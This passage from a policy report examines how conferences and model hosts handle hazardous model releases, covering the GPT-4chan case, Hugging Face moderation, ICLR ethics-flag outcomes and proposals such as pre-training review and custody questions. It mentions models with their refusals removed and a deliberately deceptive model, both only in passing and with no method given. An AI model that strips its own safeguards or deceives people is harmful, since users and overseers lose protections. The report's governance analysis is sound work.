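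That recommendation can still reduce later downloads. NeurIPS doesn't let authors upload a revised paper in July, but they can change the settings on the model's download page the same afternoon. How much this helps depends on how quickly people lose interest in the model. If daily downloads fall by 5% a day, the share that has already happened after 61 days is:

1 − 0.95^61 ≈ 0.96

| Daily fall in downloads | Share before ethics review starts (day 61) | Share before the decision (day 141) |
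|---|---|---|
| 5% | 96% | 99.9% |
| 1% | 46% | 76% |

These rates are invented, but they show that gating a model in July matters more if people keep returning to it than if interest fades after a week.

### What arXiv and Hugging Face check

arXiv's volunteer moderators look at papers before they appear. According to arXiv's page *Volunteer Moderators*, they make quick checks that a submission is in the right subject area and likely to interest professional researchers. Most papers pass quickly. arXiv can turn down a paper for reasons such as plagiarism, a lack of original research or offensive images. Its published list of reasons doesn't include a dangerous model, although arXiv says the list is incomplete and it can decline anything.

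After arXiv announces a paper, it treats the paper as part of the permanent scholarly record. It can withdraw a paper that breaks its rules, but this would not affect weights hosted on another site.

ArXiv's moderators would have little time for a harder job. According to CERN Courier, the number of submissions arXiv holds for a closer look has been rising quickly, which puts a major strain on staff and volunteers. The Decoder reports that arXiv lacks the resources for in-depth quality checks and now relies more on outside peer review to filter review articles and position papers in computer science. Ordinary research papers are exempt, so a paper that comes with a hazardous model can go online without peer review, even though a survey that releases nothing may have to pass it first.

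According to eSafety's *Hugging Face*, a guide from Australia's online safety regulator, the site that hosts the weights works with a company that scans models for malicious code, and users can see the results before downloading. A model that writes excellent phishing emails could pass this scan, because its file does nothing harmful to the computer.

Hugging Face also has a content policy, and *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2023) traces how it developed. The site's first terms of service, from May 2021, let the company remove anything it had a concern about and contained very little else about moderation. In August 2022 the company published rules for comments and discussions, but for models and datasets it only invited public feedback. It extended the rules to models in June 2023. By August 2023 the list of restricted content included malware, nonconsensual sexual content,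 and content promoting weapons development or scams. In less clear cases, staff could consider a model's origin, how its developers handled it and how people had used it, and they could limit access.

Gorwa and Veale describe three things a host might judge: what the developer intends, what users have done with the model, and what the model could do. Intention is the easiest to check, because developers usually describe it on the model's page. Checking the other two takes monitoring or technical skill.

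A rule based on intention works poorly for academic models. Suppose a safety laboratory posts a model that it trained to deceive people, so that others can test lie detectors on it. The laboratory isn't promoting deception and would truthfully say so on the model's page. Hugging Face could still act under its ban on content that "harms others", but staff would need to know about the harm or predict it.

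Violating a licence is one ground for removal under Hugging Face's policy that requires no judgement about danger. Some base models have licences that forbid particular uses. One family of licences that the company supports forbids generating realistic depictions of people without disclosing that they are synthetic. If researchers turn a model with such a licence into a tool for impersonation, Hugging Face may be able to remove it for breaking the licence.

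Hugging Face enforces its content policy unevenly. The policy forbids models for making pornographic images of female celebrities, but Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* found dozens of them on the site, with file names that made their purpose plain. Staff who miss those are unlikely to spot a hazardous model released with a paper, because its name may be dull and its page full of benchmark scores. Hugging Face's *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3* describes moderating models as a unique challenge and says that the company weighs competing considerations case by case.

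### GPT-4chan, a model that the host withdrew

In June 2022 Yannic Kilcher, a machine learning researcher with a popular YouTube channel, released GPT-4chan. He had fine-tuned GPT-J, a public language model, on about 134 million posts from the political board of 4chan, a forum notorious for racism. He then used the new model to run bots that posted on the board. Mellor (2022), in *‘This breaches every principle of human research ethics’*, reported that ten bots wrote 30,000 posts in two 24-hour periods, about a tenth of everything on the board, without telling users they were bots.

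Kilcher put the weights on Hugging Face, where anyone could download them or try the model on its page. He published his video on 3 June, and a safety researcher complained to a Hugging Face employee that day. Three days after the model went online, the company's chief executive, Clément Delangue, called the experiment "pretty bad and inappropriate". He was still willing to keep the model up if Kilcher added warnings and turned off the features that let non-technical visitors use it.

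Hugging Face put the model behind an access gate on 7 June and soon afterwards blocked access completely. By then users had downloaded it more than 1,400 times, according to The Gradient (2022), an online magazine about AI. Several people posted copies elsewhere and shared links on Twitter, Reddit and Hacker News.

Hugging Face limited access four days after the video appeared, while the earliest ethics review in the NeurIPS example came after 61 days. But Hugging Face was responding to public anger over a video that reached 143,000 views, and few models from conference papers get that much attention.

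Kilcher had contacted Hugging Face before the release, but its gating feature wasn't ready. Lewis Tunstall, who worked there, later wrote that they probably should have asked Kilcher to wait. The Gradient points out that Kilcher could also have shared the model only with researchers who contacted him, as he had offered to do with his logs of the bots' conversations.

Kilcher replied that nobody had shown him a concrete case of harm, and that people could do the same things with existing models. The Gradient answered that he had saved would-be harassers much of the work. The project took him roughly three months, so he did save them work, though a determined person could have repeated the fine-tuning. The Gradient also claims that the 1,400 downloads clearly did not come from researchers, but offers no evidence about who downloaded the model.

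A conference could not have stopped any of this, because Kilcher did not need a reviewer's approval for the release. According to The Gradient, he had planned to write a paper about whether the bots could pass as human but dropped the idea.

### Copies and methods in other people's hands

In 2025, after pressure from payment processors, the model-sharing site Civitai announced that it would ban models depicting real people. Users organised to save the models before they disappeared, and 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* describes how they downloaded the files and uploaded them again to Hugging Face. Civitai had given uploaders a short notice period, which also gave others time to make copies.

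An ethics condition could have a similar effect. If a conference told authors to restrict access to their model within six weeks and the reviews became public, people who wanted the model would know to download it before the deadline. Program chairs who want access restricted would do better to ask privately and confirm that the restriction is in place before publishing anything about the paper.

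A method can also spread without a copy of the original model. Kilcher started from GPT-J, which other people had released, and a dataset of 4chan posts that researchers had released and presented at an academic conference in 2020. The dataset's creators had not released a hate-speech generator, so a reviewer could not have asked them to restrict access to one. The Gradient lists four papers in which researchers trained or used models to generate hate speech, mostly to improve software that detects it. None of the researchers released a model trained to generate hate speech, but each paper described an approach that readers could follow.

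Once a paper explains how to remove a chat model's refusals, readers can apply the technique to newer and more capable models than the one tested. The weights released with the paper may soon be among the less useful ones available.

### Penalties after publication

NeurIPS reserves the right to investigate at any time, including after the conference, whether authors followed its code of ethics, and it gives an address for reporting violations. Someone who finds a dangerous model in December can therefore still report a paper accepted in September. The table lists the penalties in the code.

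| Penalty | What it does to the authors | Copies already downloaded | New downloads |
|---|---|---|---|
| rejecting the paper | they can submit it elsewhere | no effect | no direct effect |
| removal from the reviewing system | they lose their place in the conference's review process | no effect | no direct effect |
| revoking publication status | the paper no longer counts as a NeurIPS publication | no effect | may fall if fewer people find the paper |
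| giving their names to sister conferences | other organisers learn of the violation | no effect | no direct effect |
| informing their home institutions | an employer or university may investigate | no effect | may stop if the institution orders them to take down the model |
| sanctions at future NeurIPS conferences | they may be unable to submit | no effect | no direct effect |

Only notifying the authors' institution gives someone with authority over them a reason to deal with the files. A university could tell a research group to remove its public download and clean up the shared folder where it keeps the other versions.

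The list of penalties seems to come from the NeurIPS policy on authors and reviewers who secretly cooperate to get good reviews. The penalties there are nearly the same, and the ethics version still refers to informing the institutions of the "colluding parties". These penalties make more sense for collusion, where removing the paper undoes most of the damage. NeurIPS can also revoke a paper's publication status if nobody presents it.

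The penalties apply only to violations of the code. Because the clause on releasing risky models is only a "should", authors who release such a model with a warning can argue that they broke no rule.

The threat of a penalty might work better than the penalty itself. A team that expects an ethics reviewer to object could restrict access to its model beforehand, or decide not to release it. ACL similarly advises organisers to put ethics rules in their calls for papers because this may deter submissions with straightforward ethical problems, and gives the example of a paper that doesn't properly disclose how annotators were paid.

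If the prospect of review influenced how authors work, some effect should be visible after a reviewer raises a concern. The best evidence comes from ICLR.

### What authors changed after an ethics flag

Nishi and colleagues tracked what authors did next with flagged papers. Of the 2,498 flagged ICLR submissions, 1,857 were rejected or withdrawn. The researchers searched OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research papers, for later public versions, using titles, authors' surnames and distinctive terms from the abstracts. The search returned 6,618 candidates. They kept the 601 best matches, read each pair and confirmed 446 as resubmissions.

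For each paper, they found the reviewer's concern and compared the relevant parts of the two versions. They counted a revision as a change to the research only if it altered the methods (such as data, models or experiments) or the procedures (such as consent, access or release). They counted a new paragraph on possible harms as a rhetorical change.

| Change after the flag | Resubmissions | Share |
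|---|---|---|
| no observable change | 217 | 49% |
| mainly rhetorical | 153 | 34% |
| both procedures and methods | 57 | 13% |
| mainly procedures | 14 | 3% |
| mainly methods | 5 | 1% |
| **Total** | 446 | 100% |

Only 76 resubmissions (17%) changed the research. Some added safety evaluations or ethics board approval, and others removed people's identifiers or changed who could access the data. Nishi and colleagues don't count how many changed the release of a model. At most 71 of the 446 resubmissions could have done so, and the number is probably much smaller because release is only one of several procedures.

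Some flags are mistaken, so the 17% doesn't measure how often a justified complaint succeeds. At NeurIPS in 2021, both ethics reviewers saw no issue in about 35% of flagged papers. If the same share of flags were mistaken here, about 156 of these papers would have needed no changes. Even if all 76 changes came from the remaining 290, only about a quarter of the justified flags would have led to a change in the research.

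The search method may also have missed the papers that changed most. Nishi and colleagues ranked candidates by how closely their titles, authors and abstracts resembled the originals, so a project rebuilt after a flag would have been harder to recognise. Recent papers also had less time to reappear, and more than two-fifths of the flags came from 2026.

A larger gap in the study is that it omits projects that authors abandoned. If a flag persuaded a team to drop a plan for a toxin-design model, review would have had its greatest possible effect, but the study would not record it. Nishi and colleagues acknowledge that they may therefore underestimate the influence of review. A missing resubmission on its own is weak evidence of an abandoned project, though, because the authors may have given up on publishing and left the model online.

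The study also covers every kind of ethical concern and doesn't break down the 446 cases by type. Authors can often answer a complaint about consent or privacy by providing new paperwork or deleting names from a dataset. A complaint that a model is dangerous to release may be harder to answer, because open access to the model is sometimes the point of the paper.

### Promises during review and afterwards

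Nishi and colleagues read the complete review histories of 25 papers to find out why authors changed so little. Authors often answered ethical criticism at length during the discussion, when reviewers could still raise their scores. Some conceded part of the criticism but left this out of the later version of the paper. Others treated the concern as a dispute about the conventions of their discipline.

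They also invited these papers' authors to half-hour interviews, and three of the 25 agreed. The first had mostly added tables and metrics before resubmitting and described peer review as a way "to filter out papers". This author discounted reviewers who repeated objections to passages the team had already rewritten.

The second team accepted several concerns as fair, but thought the main criticism was about presentation. It cut the disputed part entirely, rewrote the introduction for computer scientists and recruited 5,000 people for another round of annotation. The third team rewrote the abstract and introduction, left the methods and results almost unchanged, and compared review to a "coin flip".

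Three interviews cannot show how common these attitudes are, and the people who agreed to be interviewed may have had stronger opinions than those who didn't. But the interviews do fit the pattern in the larger sample, where authors rewrote what reviewers would read and seldom described an ethics flag as a reason to do different research.

If a paper is rejected, a promise made during the discussion period to restrict its released model may never be kept. Suppose a team tells a NeurIPS ethics reviewer in July that it will put its voice-cloning model behind an access form, and NeurIPS rejects the paper in September on technical grounds. The promise was about the final version, which NeurIPS will not publish. Nobody at NeurIPS has any reason to check the download page, and the team can send the paper to another conference without mentioning the promise.

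When a paper is resubmitted, the new reviewers are unlikely to learn of a concern raised in an earlier review about the model's danger. NeurIPS tells reviewers not to look for earlier reviews of a resubmitted paper, because doing so could reveal who the authors are. Reviewers who judged the paper at another venue must not assume it is unchanged. These rules protect authors from being judged on an old draft or a reviewer's mistake, but they also mean the new panel has to notice the danger for itself. At ICLR, usually only one reviewer had raised the concern the first time.

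ACL Rolling Review could in principle do better, because one service handles papers over many cycles. But according to ACL's recommendations, its ethics chairs track flagged papers in a separate spreadsheet for each cycle. Ethics reviewers' names carry over automatically between cycles. The recommendations don't mention carrying over a flag when authors resubmit a paper.

### Influence on the next paper

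Supporters of ethics review can reply that it mainly affects future releases. Researchers need accepted papers to get jobs and grants, and people are more likely to read and cite work from a major conference. If reviewers regularly object to careless releases, authors may learn to plan a gated release from the start, and students may copy them.

Authors clearly care what reviewers think, since they rewrite whole introductions to satisfy them. The second interviewee told Nishi and colleagues that reviewers "have so much power shaping what stories get seen". In 76 resubmissions, authors also changed their methods or procedures, although Nishi and colleagues caution that authors may change a project for reasons unrelated to the review.

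The claim about the next paper remains untested. Nishi and colleagues followed each project into its next version but did not look at the same authors' later work. A team could leave its flagged paper unchanged and still release its next model more carefully.

Nobody seems to have measured whether flagged papers receive fewer citations, or whether a rejection on ethical grounds harms an author's career. This would be hard to study at NeurIPS, because outsiders can't tell which papers reviewers flagged. At ICLR a researcher could compare flagged papers with similar unflagged ones that had the same scores, but would have to separate the effect of the flag from the effect of the controversy that prompted it.

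The evidence on whether review changes norms about releasing models is mixed. In the four hate-speech papers that The Gradient lists, the researchers withheld models they could have posted, and one team, which built the ToxiGen dataset, asked people to state their intentions on a form before giving them access. All four teams were writing for academic readers, so the prospect of review may have encouraged this caution. But people who study hate speech probably understand its dangers better than most, and might have been careful anyway.

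After GPT-4chan, much of the pressure came from outside peer review. Hundreds of AI researchers signed a statement condemning the deployment on 21 June 2022, less than three weeks after Kilcher's video about the project, and Hugging Face published its first content policy that August. Career pressure works best on people who need conference papers, and Kilcher didn't need one for this project. His video became the fifth most watched on his channel.

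## Proposed changes to review

Researchers usually submit a paper for peer review after they have trained the model, and sometimes after other people have downloaded it. Two groups of researchers therefore propose reviewing risky projects before training begins. Other proposals would keep review after submission but change what authors declare, which papers ethics reviewers see, or what happens after a rejection.

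### Review before the model exists

Hanke and colleagues propose weighing the risks and benefits of some biological models before anyone trains them. A model would need this review if its developers could reasonably expect it to have a dangerous ability, such as predicting changes that would help a virus spread, or if they planned to train it on sensitive data. Sensitive data means anything above the lowest of five proposed Biosecurity Data Levels, which rank datasets by how much they could help a model do harm.

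At a university, the lead researcher would report the project and an institutional board would support the review. Funders could also identify projects that need review when they read grant applications. The reviewers would raise a model's risk score if its developers planned an open release, if nobody else had the training data, or if the model was likely to outperform public ones. They would also score the model's benefits, combine the two scores, and recommend safeguards in proportion to the combined score. These safeguards range from leaving out some data to sharing the model only with vetted users and, as a last resort, not building it.

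Reviewers would thus discuss releasing the weights before the model is trained. The approach suits biology because many biological models have a single purpose that developers know from the start. EVEScape, for example, was built to predict viral mutations that evade the immune system. Hanke and colleagues contrast such models with general-purpose ones, whose dangerous abilities emerge unintentionally. But a team that sets out to remove a chat model's refusals also knows the model's purpose in advance, so a similar review could cover many of the hazardous models in machine learning papers.

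The main weakness is that the lead researcher decides whether to report the project, and may lose time or funding by doing so. Hanke and colleagues acknowledge this. Reviewers would also need to understand AI, biosecurity and national security, and few people know all three. Nobody has yet tested the framework. Its designers call for pilots and suggest applying it to past projects to see whether a review would have changed them.

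Nishi and colleagues want AI conferences to require an ethics submission before authors can submit a full paper. Ethics reviewers could then question the data collection and experimental design while the authors can still change them.

Requiring an outline from every author would create an enormous workload for reviewers. NeurIPS received 21,575 main-track submissions in 2025. If it had the same 396 ethics reviewers as in 2023, each would have to read about 54 outlines, plus those of projects that never became papers. A conference could limit the rule to risky projects, but it would again depend on authors to identify them.

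Computer security researchers have tried a voluntary version. Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues, in *Reflection, Education, Consistency*, studied ethics policies at the four leading security conferences and interviewed 20 researchers, half of them senior. Two senior interviewees recalled a service that answered authors' questions about the ethics of their papers. Organisers dropped it because few people used it, and because people who write troublesome papers may not think about ethics beforehand. A compulsory submission would reach those people, but everyone else would have to go through the same process.

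### Finding more papers and questioning "no risk" answers

The NeurIPS 2021 chairs ran keyword searches late in the review process and found papers that reviewers had missed. They recommended running such searches early and sending the matches to ethics review automatically. Samy Bengio and colleagues did not report how many matches were false alarms, so it is unclear how much unnecessary review this would create. The searches would also favour authors who say little about misuse, because papers that describe the danger candidly contain more of the search terms.

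One of Hantke and colleagues' interviewees suggested that ethics committees also read a random sample of papers nobody had flagged. Suppose again that 100 of the 21,575 NeurIPS submissions came with a hazardous model. A random sample of 300 papers would include one or two of them:

300 × 100 / 21,575 ≈ 1.4

Sampling is therefore a poor way to catch hazardous models, but unlike keyword searches, it would give organisers a direct estimate of how many papers with ethical problems of any kind their reviewers miss.

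Jinnath and Zhao would change the ACL form. They recommend requiring authors to explain every "no" answer, with a minimum word count, and having reviewers look harder at the question on risks when the paper doesn't discuss any. They would also disable the sub-questions when authors answer "no" to the parent question.

The first change would take almost no effort, but it would affect few papers. In the EMNLP 2025 main track, about 38 papers answered "no" on risks without explaining why, while roughly 740 answered N/A, which requires no explanation. Requiring a one-sentence explanation for N/A would reach far more of the authors who dismiss the question. A minimum word count would help less, because a language model can pad an answer in seconds.

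Disabling the sub-questions could make the form less useful, because a team that wrongly says it created no artifacts may reveal a model in its answers to them. Software could instead show the authors the conflicting answers and prompt them to correct one.

The main drawback is the time reviewers would spend looking up the cited passages. Jinnath and Zhao's software retrieved the text of cited sections about 91% of the time, so a conference could show reviewers the passage next to the answer. Jinnath and Zhao did not test whether any of their proposed changes would produce better answers.

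### Carrying a flag to the next conference

When authors resubmit a rejected paper, the new reviewers usually don't know that somebody flagged it before. Nishi and colleagues' main recommendation is that authors confidentially tell the new conference the category of concern flagged earlier, and whether they changed the research or dispute the concern. An independent ethics reviewer would then assess the paper from scratch. The technical reviewers and area chair would not see the earlier review, the scores or the name of the previous conference.

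About three-quarters of the flagged ICLR papers that Nishi and colleagues collected were rejected or withdrawn. At that rate, about 820 of the 1,100 papers flagged in 2026 might be resubmitted. If they all went to ICML, each of its 56 ethics reviewers would get about 15. The real number would be lower, since the researchers could confirm a later version for only 24% of the rejected or withdrawn papers, which would be about 200 of the 820.

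The proposal relies on authors to report earlier flags honestly, even though doing so brings them an extra review. Another conference could check some of their answers against ICLR's public reviews, but it could not check them for a paper that NeurIPS had rejected unless the two conferences shared their flags. Authors would have to report even mistaken flags, though they could explain why they disagree. Nishi and colleagues have not tested the idea.

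For a hazardous model, the new conference would also need to know what the authors had promised the previous one. If a team had told its first ethics reviewer that it would restrict access to its voice-cloning model, the second reviewer could check the download page to see whether it had.

### What security conferences require

Security researchers often discover flaws that criminals could exploit. Under coordinated disclosure, they tell the software's maintainers before they tell the public, so that there is time for a repair. USENIX's *Announcement and Call for Papers* (2026), which set the rules for that year's USENIX Security conference, allowed reviewers to reject a paper if its authors had not disclosed a flaw before submission and gave no convincing ethical argument for waiting. It also required authors to declare that their plans for after publication were ethical.

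USENIX has since relaxed its rule on discussing ethics, according to the list of changes for the 2027 conference in its *Announcement and Preliminary Call for Papers* (2026).

| USENIX Security | Discussion of ethics | If authors leave it out |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | compulsory, in its own section | rejection, in many cases |
| 2026 | compulsory, in an appendix of up to one page | chairs may reject the paper without review |
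| 2027 | strongly encouraged, in an appendix | organisers may ask for more information |

The 2027 organisers can still reject a paper on ethical grounds. They recommend the 2026 guidelines, which contain the disclosure rule, but only as a source of examples and advice.

Hantke and colleagues report that USENIX Security rejected over 20% of papers in the first round of submissions for 2025, mainly because they lacked an ethics section. These rejections were due more to authors missing a new requirement than to dangerous research. Only 28.3% of the conference's 2024 papers contained any ethics-related terms, so the requirement was a large change for most authors.

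The interviewees disagreed about whether it worked. One said they had thought more about ethics for this conference than for any other. Two junior researchers admitted copying phrases from other papers or having a language model write the section. One former chair said that "almost anyone I've talked to hates it". This resembles what happened at NeurIPS, which made impact statements compulsory in 2020 and dropped the requirement a year later.

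The disclosure rule would be harder to apply to model weights. Partnership on AI, an organisation that brings companies and researchers together to discuss responsible AI, points out that software usually has an owner who can fix a flaw. But nobody can change human vision so that people recognise fake video, and a developer cannot fix the copies of a chat model that people have already downloaded.

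A conference could still borrow the deadline and the duty to give reasons. It could require a team with a hazardous model to restrict access before submitting, or to argue convincingly that a public release is safer. This would be stricter than the NeurIPS code, which recommends safeguards but does not require them. The rule would not help if the team had posted the weights months earlier, and USENIX, like NeurIPS, allows preprints during review.

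USENIX also has a useful way to check that authors keep their promises. If a paper needs small changes, the conference accepts it only after a shepherd, a reviewer who oversees the revisions, approves them. In 2027 authors will have 12 days between notification and the approval deadline, which would be plenty of time to put a model behind an access form and show the shepherd.

The conference's open science policy is a worse fit. In 2027 every paper must describe its code, data and models and explain how to get them. If the authors can make these public, USENIX accepts the paper only on condition that they do. USENIX recognises "adversarial risk" as a reason to withhold a model, but authors only have to justify withholding, not releasing. The 2026 rules gave the example of holding back an attack until defences are in place, but for a model without refusals they may never be.

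USENIX also wants reviewers to see withheld artifacts where possible, through anonymous links that do not track visitors. This protects the reviewers' identities, but authors who share a hazardous model this way can't tell who has downloaded it. It would be safer to let reviewers query a copy on a server that the conference controls.

### Delaying release

Partnership on AI has published a white paper with six recommendations for researchers, research leaders, and conferences and journals. Its online resources describe several ways to release risky work gradually. Authors might publish weaker versions of a model first, announce a release date in advance, or wait for an event, such as another group nearing the same result.

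It also sketches how a conference could handle delayed publication. Authors would tell reviewers at submission that they were considering a delay and ask for their opinion. If the paper was accepted, the authors could ask the conference to publish it on a later date, and withdraw it if the conference refused. They would keep a log of accepted but unpublished papers to show employers. To prove when they had the result, they could publish a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the file that reveals nothing about its contents but lets anyone check the file later.

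This would remove one reason for posting a preprint early. But a competitor could still publish a similar system without safeguards during the delay. Partnership on AI offers these steps only as a rough example. USENIX Security already allows a limited delay. Authors whose papers are accepted in the first round for 2027 can ask the conference to hold them back until it opens in August, about seven months after final versions are due. For a hazardous model, publishing the paper on time and delaying only the weights would often be enough.

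### Three questions about custody

None of these proposals would reveal who holds copies of an unreleased model. The three questions below are an illustration written for this report, and no conference uses them. Authors who had built a model with a high risk of misuse would answer them, whether or not they planned to release it. Their answers would go in confidence to the program chairs and an ethics reviewer, and would not name servers or folders.

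The table tests the questions on the invented university group that removed a chat model's refusals and decided not to post the weights.

| Question | Truthful answer from the group | What the group could still fix |
|---|---|---|
| Who can copy the model today, including saved checkpoints and add-ons? | anyone with an account on the department's cluster, including some former students; a former colleague with a copy on a laptop; anyone with a link that never expires | close the folder, cancel the link and ask the colleague to delete the copy |
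| Whom outside the team have you given it to, and how did you decide? | two people who wrote from private email addresses; we have no criteria | write criteria for future requests, but not recover the two copies |
| Who is responsible for the remaining copies, and when will that person delete them? | nobody, and we have set no date | name someone and delete the versions it doesn't need |

The group could give acceptable answers to every item on the NeurIPS checklist, but under the proposed change it would have to lie or admit to a problem. Most of the fixes would take an afternoon, and the group might make them before submission to avoid embarrassment.

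The questions probably would not achieve much more. The group might not know that former students' accounts still work, and reviewers could not check. ACL's questions about annotators are just as concrete, yet introducing them had no clear immediate effect on what authors reported. Chairs would also need to set a minimum standard, such as a list of named people with access and no open links. Otherwise, two ethics reviewers could judge the same answer differently.

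The benefit of removing dangerous files from a release also depends on the model. It would be small for a chat model that anyone can rebuild, but large for a toxin-design model trained on private data.

### Who would do the work, and where papers would go

Almost every proposal would require more ethics reviewers, and conferences already struggle to find enough. Partnership on AI suggests a shared pool of advisers, including security experts and social scientists, who would sign confidentiality agreements and help both authors and reviewers. Authors might welcome the help, since only 37.5% of the 48 language researchers whom Kaffee and colleagues surveyed felt positive about their institution's support in preventing misuse. Hantke and colleagues asked their interviewees about a single ethics committee for all four security conferences, and they rated the idea 4 out of 5 on average. The interviewees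 had been told to ignore practical obstacles, but several still doubted that anyone would have time to serve.

Extra checks also delay harmless research. Partnership on AI recommends identifying low-risk work quickly so that reviewers can concentrate on the rest, and warns that researchers may avoid a process they find too cumbersome. The custody questions would add fairly little delay because most authors would never see them. Requiring an early ethics submission for every paper would add the most delay.

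Restricting a model makes it harder for others to check the results. Partnership on AI imagines a conference that requires open data rejecting a paper because the team withheld its training data for safety. USENIX's exemption for adversarial risk would prevent that, as long as reviewers accept the team's reasons. Hosting the model would let other researchers test many of the claims, though not those that depend on examining the weights.

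Authors can also take their work to a conference that asks fewer questions. One of Hantke and colleagues' interviewees had seen one of the four security conferences reject a paper on ethical grounds and another accept it. Two others were not worried, because publishing in a less prestigious venue does little for a researcher's career. That reasoning is fair for papers, but a model is just as easy to download whichever conference publishes its paper. A common policy would leave authors fewer conferences with looser rules to choose from. Conferences could agree on a few shared questions and a way to tell each other about flagged papers without merging their committees. This still wouldn't cover authors who post a model and never submit a paper.
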